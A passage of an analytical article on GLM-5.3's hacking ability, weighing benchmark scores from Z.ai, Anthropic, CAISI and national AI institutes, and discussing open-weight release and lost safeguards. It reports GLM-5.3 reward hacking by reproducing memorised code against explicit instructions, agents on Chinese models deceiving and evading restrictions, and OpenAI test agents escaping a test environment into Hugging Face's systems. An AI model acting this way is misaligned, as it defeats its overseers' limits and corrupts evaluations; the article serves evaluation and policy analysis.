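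Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, solved 157 tasks in two hours, so GLM-5.3 was behind it on this test too. But GLM-5.3 was close to GPT-5.5, which solved 120, and far ahead of GLM-5.2.

Z.ai used only 869 of the 898 tasks and doesn't explain why. If Anthropic ran the full set, Mythos 5 attempted 29 more tasks than GLM-5.3. Even if it solved all 29, it would still have solved 152 of the other 869 in two hours and 218 in six, well above GLM-5.3's totals.

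#### What two hours means

Z.ai adjusted its time limits for each model's speed. It calculated how long the model's output would take at a standard rate (115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3) and added the time spent on everything else, such as running programs. This stops a busy server from lowering a model's score, but it gives a fast model more tokens to work with.

If the models spent all their time generating tokens, GLM-5.3 could produce about 828,000 in two hours, while Kimi K3, at 40 tokens per second, could produce only 288,000. With two hours each, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks and Kimi K3 solved 36. With six hours, Kimi K3 could produce 864,000 tokens, slightly more than GLM-5.3 could in two, and it solved 70 tasks. About half of GLM-5.3's two-hour lead therefore seems to come from its speed.

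Z.ai gives no such rate for Mythos 5, and Wang, Schiller and colleagues measured ordinary elapsed time, so the two-hour limits may not be equivalent. Lee and Brumley avoided time limits for this reason, noting that the number of turns models took in ExploitGym's two hours varied about eightfold. The adjustment makes the exact ratio between GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 uncertain, but it would have to put GLM-5.3 at a large disadvantage to explain a gap of 76 tasks.

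The totals for both models probably overstate how many working attacks they could produce outside a test. In the paper's main results, standard defences were off. When the researchers turned them on and repeated the successful tasks, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Z.ai doesn't mention these defences, so it presumably left them off too.

### Finding a flaw that nobody knows about

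In the main version of CyberGym, the model is told that there is a flaw and roughly what to look for, and it only has to confirm that the flaw is real. Z.ai describes CyberGym as a test of "vulnerability discovery", and Baptista and Chen similarly write that it measures whether a model can identify flaws and confirm that they are real.

Someone searching for new flaws has no such description and may spend days on code that turns out to be sound. When a program crashes, they have to work out whether the crash is a security problem and whether someone has already reported it, with no repaired version to check against.

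The description makes a big difference. Wang, Shi and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the same tasks with different amounts of information. It solved 3.5% without a description, 9.4% with the usual description, and 17.1% when it was also given the location of the crash and the repair.

The CyberGym researchers also found new flaws by accident. In 759 cases, an input crashed the repaired version of a program as well as the old one. These inputs failed the test because they hadn't isolated the intended flaw, but they might have triggered a different one. The researchers tried them on the latest versions of the programs, and 35 still caused a crash. After examining those by hand and removing duplicates, the researchers were left with nine previously unknown vulnerabilities.

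noze calculates from this that people have to sort through about 84 crashes for every new flaw. But it mistakes the 759 crashes for the result of a search for new flaws, when the models were trying to reproduce old ones. The other crashes weren't all false alarms either. Some came from incomplete repairs, and others may have come from real flaws that developers had since fixed.

A separate experiment better shows how much checking a search requires. The researchers gave two models the latest code of 431 projects, without any descriptions, and told them to look for flaws. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, from which people confirmed 22 new vulnerabilities. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes and found seven. Together, the models caused about two and a half crashes for each new vulnerability. GPT-5 found only about one vulnerability for every 20 projects.

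GPT-5 was also better than GPT-4.1 at reproducing known flaws, so Wang, Shi and colleagues consider CyberGym a reliable guide to real-world ability. The two skills plausibly go together, but two models are not much evidence, and both were far weaker than the models of 2026. Models that all score about 84% on known flaws could still differ a lot in how many new ones they find. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) presents a newer test covering the whole process from discovery to repair, but Z.ai's model card has no score for it.

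### The disclosure ledger

Z.ai's best evidence that its models can find new flaws is the Security Disclosure Ledger, a public register it opened when it launched GLM-5.3. The ledger listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, including parts of the Linux kernel and Apache software, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

On 18 August, noze counted 53 findings that Z.ai had made public and 2,383 still under embargo. Embargoes are normal because publishing details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, but they meant that outsiders could check the details of only 2% of the findings. The count also doesn't show how many flaws the developers had repaired.

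This appears to be the latest published count. Security researchers usually wait up to 90 days for a fix before publishing a flaw. If Z.ai does the same, its embargo on flaws it had reported by launch day would have ended by 12 November, and outsiders could now check far more of the list.

#### Who found the flaws

Security companies and university laboratories submitted most of the findings.

| Partner | Findings | Share |
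|---|---|---|
| Clouditera Security | 1,364 | 56% |
| Tsinghua University's NASP laboratory | 325 | 13% |
| Nankai University's AOSP laboratory | 212 | 9% |
| NSFOCUS | 205 | 8% |
| Others | 330 | 14% |

*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab among the other participants. noze's conclusion that the totals reflect a disclosure programme rather than a model seems fair, because specialists may have chosen promising code, run the models inside their own tools and discarded the false alarms. NSFOCUS's CyberGym result shows how much a partner's software can add. The totals don't show how many flaws a GLM model would have found without this help, or how many false reports people had to reject.

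Sources also disagree about how serious the flaws are. noze counts 1,097 in the ledger's two highest classes, critical and high. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) describes the same 1,097 as medium to high. noze's severity rating is probably more reliable because noze took its figure from the ledger itself.

The flaws are also surprisingly old. SemiAnalysis cites Z.ai's figures, which put their average age at 26.6 years and date the oldest to 1981. The nine new flaws found during the CyberGym tests had existed for an average of 969 days, less than three years. Those were in projects that Google's service tests continuously, so most old flaws of that kind were already gone. Z.ai's average may cover only some of the entries, or its partners may have searched a lot of old code that few people had checked. Flaws are easier to find in such code,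 so a large total is less impressive if most of it comes from there.

#### Comparison with Anthropic's list

Anthropic keeps a similar list of flaws found by its Claude models, including an early version of Mythos Preview. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and knew of repairs for 629 of those vulnerabilities (12%). The 5,087 figure is not comparable with the 53 disclosed findings in Z.ai's ledger, because Anthropic counts a flaw as disclosed once it has told the project's developers, while Z.ai counts only those it has made public.

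Comparing 5,087 with 2,436 wouldn't show which company's models are better at finding flaws either. The counts are from different dates, and the companies searched different projects with different amounts of computing and human help. A fair comparison would give GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 the same unfamiliar code and the same budget, and have people check every report. Outsiders can run the GLM-5.3 half of this test with OpenVuln, a service that Z.ai launched alongside the model. It uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for vulnerabilities, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). They would need access to Mythos to run the other half.

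## What outside testers found

In July 2026, a month before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the American and British governments' AI testing institutes each published tests of the hacking ability of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Both found it about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Four organisations published tests of GLM-5.3 in September and October.

### GLM-5.2 in July

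For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave GLM-5.2 five attempts at each of 70 tasks in areas such as cryptography and the analysis of unfamiliar programs. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest normally require ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier.

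The institute also tested whether models could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Over ten runs it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI therefore put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models. In its 2025 tests, the gap for open-weight models had been six to ten months.

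UK AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it comes from only a few simulated networks. Those networks also lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. A model that stalled may have lacked the skill for the next step, or it may have been unable to keep a long job on course. The institute also warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

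*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave GLM-5.2 a rating similar to Opus 4.6's on cyber tasks, but newer American models rated much higher. CAISI put the models on a common scale by estimating each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, based on which models solved which tasks. A 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which raises a 50% chance to 91%.

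| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, steps completed | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive, puzzles solved | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

CTF-Archive is a collection of 285 difficult security puzzles. CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards for these tests, so the scores reflect what the models can do and not what the public can get from them.

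On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 completed only about half as many steps as either Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, although Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had reported in June that its abilities as an agent rivalled theirs at roughly half the running cost. GLM-5.2 was much cheaper at list prices, though. For tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI calculated a cost of $6.12 each with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Opus 4.6.

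### CAISI's test of GLM-5.3

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

CAISI had also estimated that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the American models, but those models had improved a great deal in those four months. Anthropic presented Mythos Preview shortly before mid-April, four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. So if CAISI is right, an open-weight model did repeat the April jump, and Z.ai got there from GLM-5.2 in only two months.

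CAISI also ran ExploitBench, where models try to turn known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into exploits. GLM-5.3 earned about 9.8 of 16 points per flaw, or 61%, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). Z.ai had reported 54.4%, so it doesn't seem to have exaggerated its score.

It would be easy to conclude that GLM-5.3, with 61%, had overtaken Mythos Preview, with 57.2% in July. But the 61% counts the best of three attempts at each flaw, and the July figure is almost certainly an average over three attempts. CAISI gives it a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, which is what one gets from treating every step of every attempt as a separate result:

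41 flaws × 16 steps × 3 attempts = 1,968 results

√(0.572 × 0.428 ÷ 1,968) ≈ 0.011

The same calculation reproduces CAISI's standard errors for the other three models. A best-of-three score is at least as high as the average of the same three attempts, and usually higher, so CAISI's two figures don't show which model is better.

### Anthropic's test against Mythos Preview

Anthropic published a direct comparison twelve days after CAISI. Fasano and colleagues ran both models on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), according to Ariel Blanco's *GLM-5.3*, an article for the hosting company Donweb.

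Chance could easily explain a difference of six exploits. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.122 × 0.878 ÷ 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 ÷ 410) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points, while the gap is only 1.5. Two equally good models would differ by that much about half the time. The attempts aren't really independent either. There are 410 of them but only 41 flaws, presumably with ten attempts at each, and a model that can exploit a flaw once will often manage it again. The result is compatible with equal skill, but also with a moderate lead for Mythos Preview.

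Anthropic's set-up may have been harder than the original one. With a 13.7% chance of success per attempt, a model given three attempts at each of the 41 flaws could expect to exploit at most about 15, and fewer if it kept succeeding on the same ones. Lee and Brumley, who designed the test, saw Mythos Preview exploit 18. Anthropic may have allowed less time, or Lee and Brumley may have had a lucky run. If the set-up lowered Mythos Preview's score, it may not have lowered GLM-5.3's equally.

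Anthropic added a second test, with 100 tasks chosen at random from an internal collection based on OSS-Fuzz, Google's bug-finding service. Blanco reports that GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%. That is too few successes to tell which model is better. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never took full control, which supports the view that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold its predecessor had not.

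Fasano and colleagues also gave GLM-5.3 to a security expert for a day. With less than an hour of the expert's attention, the model found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engine of a popular browser. It combined them in a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic says it reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

This is the best outside evidence that GLM-5.3 can find flaws nobody has described to it. CyberGym, the test behind Z.ai's headline claim, mostly doesn't measure that ability. But this is a single demonstration, in which an expert chose the target and guided the work. Without a comparable day's work using Mythos 5, it can't show how close the two models are.

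### A failed first run in Japan

Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the country's Information-technology Promotion Agency, published its results for GLM-5.3 on 30 October. It also used ExploitBench, giving the model one attempt at each of the 41 flaws and up to 300 turns per attempt. Four weeks earlier, the institute had tested GLM-5.2 and concluded that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It tested GLM-5.3 to see whether that conclusion still held.

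At first, the new GLM-5.3 did far worse than the older GLM-5.2, averaging 0.61 points out of 16 compared with 2.80. The institute read the logs and found that on 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that runs and marks a model's code, so any exploit it had written for those tasks would have scored nothing.

The cause appears to have been the software that passes messages between the model and the test. Models like GLM-5.3 write out their reasoning before they act, but the logs contained this reasoning for only 6.4% of turns. The institute changed three settings so that the software explicitly requested reasoning, kept it, and sent it back to the model on the next turn. After that, GLM-5.3 submitted work on every task.

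| Model | Average score | Flaws with some control of V8's protected memory, or better | Flaws where the model took over the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 (52.1%) | 31 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 (32.6%) | 19 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 (21.0%) | 5 | 0 |

The score rose almost fourteenfold without any change to the model. A tester who stopped after the first run would have reported that Z.ai's claims were nonsense. The institute changed all three settings at once, so it doesn't know how much each contributed.

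The corrected scores look sound because GLM-5.2's 21.0% is almost the same as the 21.4% that CAISI measured in July. CAISI used the developer's recommended settings, including the one that preserves reasoning, and had first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores on other tests to check for this kind of mistake. The Opus 4.8 figure is less certain because, although it matches the institute's earlier study, it is lower than CAISI's 38.1%. GLM-5.3 would be ahead of Opus 4.8 on either figure.

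The Japanese test also settles a doubt about Z.ai's 54.4%, an average the company published without a count of finished exploits. GLM-5.3 reached the last step of the test, running code of its own choice, on seven of 41 flaws (17%). On an eighth, it gained control over which instruction the program would execute next. With so few attempts, the 17% is consistent with Anthropic's 12.2%.

日本時事新聞 lists several limits the institute put on its findings. The institute ran V8 without the rest of the browser, which has further barriers an attacker would have to get past. The flaws were all known, so GLM-5.3 may have seen explanations or even finished exploits for them in training. The marking tool checks what the submitted code achieved but not which flaw it used. But an attacker could give the model better tools and more attempts than the institute did, so a failure in the test doesn't prove that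 the model lacks the skill.

The whole run took about 74 hours and cost an estimated $679, or $16.57 per flaw. Lee and Brumley had paid about $204 per attempt with Mythos Preview. Combined with Anthropic's success rates, these prices imply a cost per finished exploit of roughly $136 with GLM-5.3 and $1,490 with Mythos Preview. The estimates mix three different set-ups and could be well off, but a tenfold difference would probably remain with better data. GLM-5.3 could therefore produce more exploits on a fixed budget, as long as it can exploit the flaws at all.

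### Why Anthropic found a smaller gap than Z.ai

GLM-5.3 is nearly level with Mythos by Anthropic's count, but Z.ai's own table shows a much larger gap on the same test, with GLM-5.3 at 54.4% and Mythos at 78.0%. The two results don't conflict, though it is odd for a company to report a larger gap than its competitor does.

| Measure | GLM-5.3 | Mythos model | GLM-5.3 as a share of Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
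| Attempts that ended in a finished exploit (Anthropic) | 12.2% | Mythos Preview, 13.7% | 89% |
| Steps completed in an average attempt (Japan's institute and CAISI) | 52.1% | Mythos Preview, 57.2% | 91% |
| Steps completed (Z.ai) | 54.4% | Mythos 5, 78.0% | 70% |

Anthropic counted finished exploits and compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, its model from April. Z.ai averaged partial progress and compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, from June. The middle row helps separate these two differences because it compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on partial progress. GLM-5.3 again scores about nine-tenths as high as Mythos Preview, so the choice of Mythos model explains most of the disagreement and the choice of measure explains little.

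Part of the gap between Mythos Preview's 57.2% and Mythos 5's 78.0% may come from the scoring. ExploitBench officially counts the best of three attempts, and CAISI's best-of-three score for GLM-5.3 is nine points higher than the Japanese single-attempt score. Even if Mythos 5 gained that much from extra attempts, it would still be well ahead of Mythos Preview.

Whether a test counts partial progress or finished exploits can matter more in other cases. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 gained at least some control of V8's protected memory on three-quarters of the flaws but took over the program on only a fifth. A model that got slightly further on average might finish twice as many exploits or no more than GLM-5.3 did, depending on which extra steps it completed.

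GLM-5.3 compares less well with Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, which uses a wider range of software. In Z.ai's two-hour runs, it solved two-thirds as many tasks as Mythos Preview had in the original study. "Close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits" fairly describes the ExploitBench results but is generous for exploit writing in general.

AsiaOne reports Anthropic's figures as 12% for GLM-5.3 and 14% for "Mythos", without saying which Mythos model it means. A reader who remembered Z.ai's announcement would naturally assume it was Mythos 5, and wrongly conclude both that Anthropic had confirmed Z.ai's claim about finding flaws and that it had extended the claim to exploiting them.

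### Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its report supports positions it already held. In April it justified restricting Mythos Preview by predicting that other companies would soon have similar models. Fasano and colleagues now write that "those models have now arrived" and criticise Z.ai for releasing GLM-5.3 with weak safeguards. Readers who accept this will think better of Anthropic's caution and may be more open to government restrictions on open-weight models, which would remove some of Anthropic's cheapest competition.

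Anthropic's choice of comparison fits that interest. It had replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 in June and could have tested the newer model. By Z.ai's figures, the gap would then have been much larger, and GLM-5.3 would have looked less alarming. But Anthropic was asking how long it took for the abilities it had withheld in April to become freely available, and Mythos Preview was a reasonable choice for that question.

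Anthropic also has a commercial reason not to say that a free model nearly matches one it offers only to selected customers. Its results agree with those of testers who don't sell models. CAISI had already placed GLM-5.3 at about the level American models had reached in April, and the Japanese institute found a similar rate of completed exploits.

CAISI also has some interest in the outcome. It is part of the US Commerce Department, which put Z.ai on its Entity List in 2025, and an American agency might be glad to find a Chinese model behind. But its ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 was higher than the one Z.ai had published. The Japanese institute has less at stake in the rivalry, and its agreement with the American results strengthens the findings considerably. Anthropic's figures are therefore probably reliable, but its conclusions about how companies should release such models need separate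 justification.

### Attacks with several stages

ExploitBench tests one part of an attack. A real intruder also has to get into a network, find the valuable machines, move between them and bring data out, often after several failures. Irregular, an AI security company, tested this wider process with 13 simulated attacks from its CyScenarioBench. The scenarios are based on real incidents. Each stage depends on the earlier ones, and the model has to choose its own route (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

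GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 tests at least once and refused none. Irregular had not recorded a better result for an open-weight model. In the successful runs, GLM-5.3 coordinated work on several machines and repaired its own scripts when they failed.

Leading American models do much better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten scenarios, though AsiaOne notes that the two tests weren't identical. Anthropic has published CyScenarioBench scores of 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. Even if GLM-5.3 had succeeded on every attempt at its three scenarios, its average across all 13 would be 23%. Both Anthropic models are newer than Mythos 5, and Anthropic may have used a different set of scenarios, but differences in set-up are unlikely to explain a gap of almost 40 points.

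Succeeding "at least once" is also a lenient standard. The model can fail and start again on a simulated network, but a failed attempt against a real company may alert its security staff. That risk may not matter to an attacker with many possible targets.

Irregular saw the same progression in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. UK AISI had also found GLM-5.2 further behind on long attacks than on individual tasks. Both results suggest that Z.ai's models come closest to American ones on short, well-defined problems. Z.ai's training methods make this plausible, because a program can easily check whether an input crashes another program, but a whole simulated intrusion is expensive to build and run.

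### Remembered code and broken instructions

Irregular also examined how GLM-5.3 reaches its answers. Its researchers put vulnerabilities into open-source code and asked the model to find them. They then used an AI agent to help review records of successful runs. In about 80% of the runs they reviewed, GLM-5.3 had reconstructed code from memory and used it.

This helps because a model that remembers the original program can compare it with the altered one. The line that differs is probably the planted flaw, even if the model doesn't understand why it is dangerous. In some runs the remembered code gave the model an early clue, but in others it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached, so "about 80%" doesn't mean that the model would have failed four times out of five without its memory.

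None of this broke any rules, but GLM-5.3 did cheat in separate tests. Irregular explicitly told the model not to output code from memory. It repeatedly reproduced memorized code word for word anyway, and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular calls this reward hacking, which means that a model gets the result its training rewards without doing the task as intended.

Z.ai's measures against cheating in training may not catch a model that reproduces memorized code, because the model can do so without opening a forbidden file or visiting a website. According to Pogorelec, Irregular warns that training could reinforce this behavior if it rewards correct answers regardless of how the model got them.

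The finding also raises the possibility that part of GLM-5.3's 84.5%, Z.ai's headline score on CyberGym, reflects memory rather than skill at analysing code. CyberGym uses flaws in open-source projects that developers had repaired by April 2025, so a model may well have seen the repaired code in training. Z.ai took precautions against the model looking up the repairs, but these can't remove what it has already learned.

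The same may be true of Mythos 5's 83.8%. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorized code, and nobody has published comparable rates of this for the two models. Memorization is therefore more a reason to question what both scores mean than to question the claim that they are about equal. It matters less for Anthropic's browser demonstration, because a model can't have memorized a repair that nobody has made yet.

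For ordinary customers, GLM-5.3's failures to follow instructions may matter more than its inflated scores. A company that lets the model work on its systems relies on it to stay within limits, such as which machines it may access. Irregular advises customers to test this before giving the model wider access. Other Chinese models have shown similar problems. AsiaOne cites a Reuters count of at least 20 studies that documented deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. There was no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operators' control on its own.

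### How many months behind

Testers often measure how far an open model lags behind closed models by counting the months between it and the closed model that performs about as well. Estimates from the second half of 2026 range from three to seven months.

| Source | Date | Open-weight model | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Separate cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months |
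| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber tasks | About 4 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | September | GLM-5.3 | Cyber tasks | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Leading open models | Cyber tasks | 6–7 months |
| Sebastian Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General benchmarks | About 3 months |

Epoch AI, a research group, published its estimate on 16 October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka, an AI researcher and writer, calculated the December figure from Artificial Analysis's benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

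CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was stronger at hacking than at other work, relative to earlier models. Its cyber rating matched that of a model four months older, while its general rating matched that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. So the subject tested can't by itself explain why Epoch AI's figure is twice Raschka's.

The date of the estimate probably matters more. CAISI and UK AISI compared release dates, so their figures don't change as a model gets older. A lag measured up to the present grows by a month every month until a better open model appears. On 16 October, Mythos Preview was six months and nine days old. If GLM-5.3 was the best open model for cyber tasks and matched the frontier of early April, open models were a little over six months behind by then. So Epoch AI's figure and CAISI's four months could describe the same gap. Raschka made his calculation in December, when newer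 open models were available.

Raschka also compared open models only with closed models that anyone can use, which excludes the Mythos line. Leaving out the strongest models can only make the lag look shorter. The exclusion matters a lot in cybersecurity, where Anthropic keeps its best models for approved customers, but less for most general work, where the public can use models close to the best.

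The estimated lag also depends on the choice of tests. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. Developers can prepare for public tests, and strong models all score near the top of the easier ones, so a lag calculated mainly from such tests tends to be short.

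A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview appeared two months apart, yet in Anthropic's internal exploit test Opus 4.6 had no successes and Mythos Preview had some. An open model two months behind in that period would have lacked the ability that worried people.

GLM-5.3's rank among open models also depends on the subject. It tied with Moonshot's Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's general index, but CAISI ranked it first among open-weight models for cybersecurity in September, after Kimi K3's release. CAISI had tested Kimi K3 jointly with UK AISI, though it calls those results preliminary and based on a small set of benchmarks. GLM-5.3 also beat Kimi K3 in Z.ai's own ExploitGym runs, partly because of its speed.

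By 3 December Moonshot had moved ahead in general ability. Raschka's calculation ranks its Kimi K3.1 Pro first among models with downloadable weights, a little over three months after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro isn't necessarily better at hacking, since Kimi K3 had equalled GLM-5.3 on the same company's general index but ranked below it for cybersecurity.

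## Making the model downloadable

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on the evening of 28 August 2026, two weeks after announcing the model. Anyone with suitable hardware could then run it without Z.ai's knowledge or permission.

### The two-week delay

From 14 August Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 only on its own servers. Accounts differ on who could use it there. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written when Z.ai had yet to release the weights, lists the model as available through the API and the GLM Coding Plan, which cost $18 to $168 a month. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* describes a limited release to trusted partners. KrASIA reports that Z.ai limited the model's most sensitive cybersecurity functions to selected partners and verified users, under a programme it called "trusted access", which probably explains the difference. Ordinary customers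 could apparently still use the model for programming.

Z.ai said it would spend the two weeks on more security checks and stronger safeguards. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

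A delay like this can also give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers get the model, but two weeks is very short compared with the usual 90 days for repairing a single flaw. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for almost five months before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, and Fasano and colleagues write that the partners used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Yet by early November Anthropic knew of repairs for only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported to developers, so even a long head start can leave a lot of software unrepaired.

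*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* names only Chinese universities and security companies as outside testers. If trusted access went mainly to organizations like these, most of the world's open-source maintainers couldn't use those functions during the two weeks.

Z.ai also changed the licence, from the permissive MIT licence for GLM-5.2 to a licence of its own for GLM-5.3. The Chinese technology site IT之家 cites Z.ai's Li Zixuan in its article *GLM-5.3* as saying that people may run the model locally, retrain it and use it commercially. An organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion must go through a security review before offering GLM-5.3 to others as a service.

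This condition covers the largest cloud companies, which could offer the model to a huge number of customers. It doesn't cover smaller hosting companies or large companies that use the model only internally, and criminals will ignore it. In August, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters, under the MIT licence with no such condition.

Hardware keeps out more people than the licence does. The German site KIberblick, in *GLM-5.3*, puts the minimum memory at 217 gigabytes. Spread over 753 billion parameters, that is only 2.3 bits for each:

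217 × 8 ÷ 753 ≈ 2.3

At full precision each parameter takes 16 bits, so the minimum must refer to a heavily compressed copy, which will usually make more mistakes than the original. Even this copy would fill three data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few people own a machine with three such chips, but members of a criminal group can rent or share one.

By 6 September, nine days after Z.ai made GLM-5.3 downloadable, the model's page showed 410,074 downloads. The number of users is probably much smaller, because a company may download the same files many times, but there were already far too many copies for anyone to recall. Other developers had also published 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones.

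### Which safeguards a downloaded copy keeps

Z.ai says it added several layers of protection to GLM-5.3. ChinaTechNews lists systems to screen risky requests and to monitor the model's work, as well as training to reject malicious tasks. The checks on who may use the most sensitive functions are another layer.

| Protection | On Z.ai's servers | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of requests | Yes | No |
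| Monitoring of the model's work | Yes | No |
| Account checks | Yes | No |
| Trained refusals | Yes | Yes, until someone retrains the model |

A screening system reads each request and can block it before the model answers. Monitoring covers a whole task, which matters because a series of requests can add up to an attack even if each one looks harmless. Account checks let Z.ai identify customers and cut them off. Z.ai runs these protections separately from the model, so someone who downloads the weights gets none of them.

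Training produced the model's refusals, like its other behaviour, so they come with the weights. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), from the news site Newsroom America, reports that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to make a safe open model comply with harmful requests. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged at launch that it couldn't control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

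Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3's safeguards failed most of the time in their tests, while those on Anthropic's Claude models held. Some of this difference comes from how the companies release their models, since Anthropic can put filters around a model it hosts. Weak safeguards weren't new for Z.ai. In July, CAISI had described GLM-5.2's results on safeguards and security as "mixed".

A company that hosts GLM-5.3 for customers can restore screening and account checks. Most legitimate users will probably use such a host, because few have the hardware to run the model themselves. The protections are therefore missing mainly for people who run their own copy, including those who do so to avoid them.

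### What defenders gain

Small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software can rarely afford a professional security audit, and most couldn't get access to a Mythos model. Z.ai's Open Source Shield programme, announced with GLM-5.3, lets maintainers have a GLM model scan their public code for flaws. Scanning software with an open-weight model also costs companies much less than using a leading closed one.

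The scanning programme doesn't depend on public weights, because Z.ai could run it entirely on its own servers. But public weights let a bank or a hospital check confidential code without sending it to Z.ai or any other company, and adapt the model to its own systems. It also doesn't have to worry that a supplier or a government will withdraw the model, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June.

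Supporters of open models often cite a break-in at Hugging Face, the platform that hosts GLM-5.3's weights. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading American models, but their safeguards made them refuse, so it used GLM-5.2. Such refusals are hard to avoid with automatic filters because an investigator has to examine malicious code and retrace the attacker's steps, and many of these requests look like an attacker's.

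*When guardrails go wrong*, a commentary from DeepLearning.AI, calls the case a clear example of open models making defence easier. It also accuses closed-model makers of lobbying harder against open competitors just as those competitors were catching up.

The case shows that defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse. It is weaker evidence that they need GLM-5.3, because Hugging Face managed with that model's predecessor, which was much worse at writing exploits. American companies could also solve the problem without publishing weights by giving approved investigators a version with fewer filters, as Anthropic already does for security teams that pass its vetting. But a company that discovers a break-in needs help the same day, and if it hasn't applied in advance, it may have to wait for approval while the attacker is still inside.

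Other defenders had reason to want GLM-5.2 too. Graphistry, which makes tools for security investigations, told Axios in June that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend for work close to the level of the best closed models. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their own systems, not only attack other people's systems.

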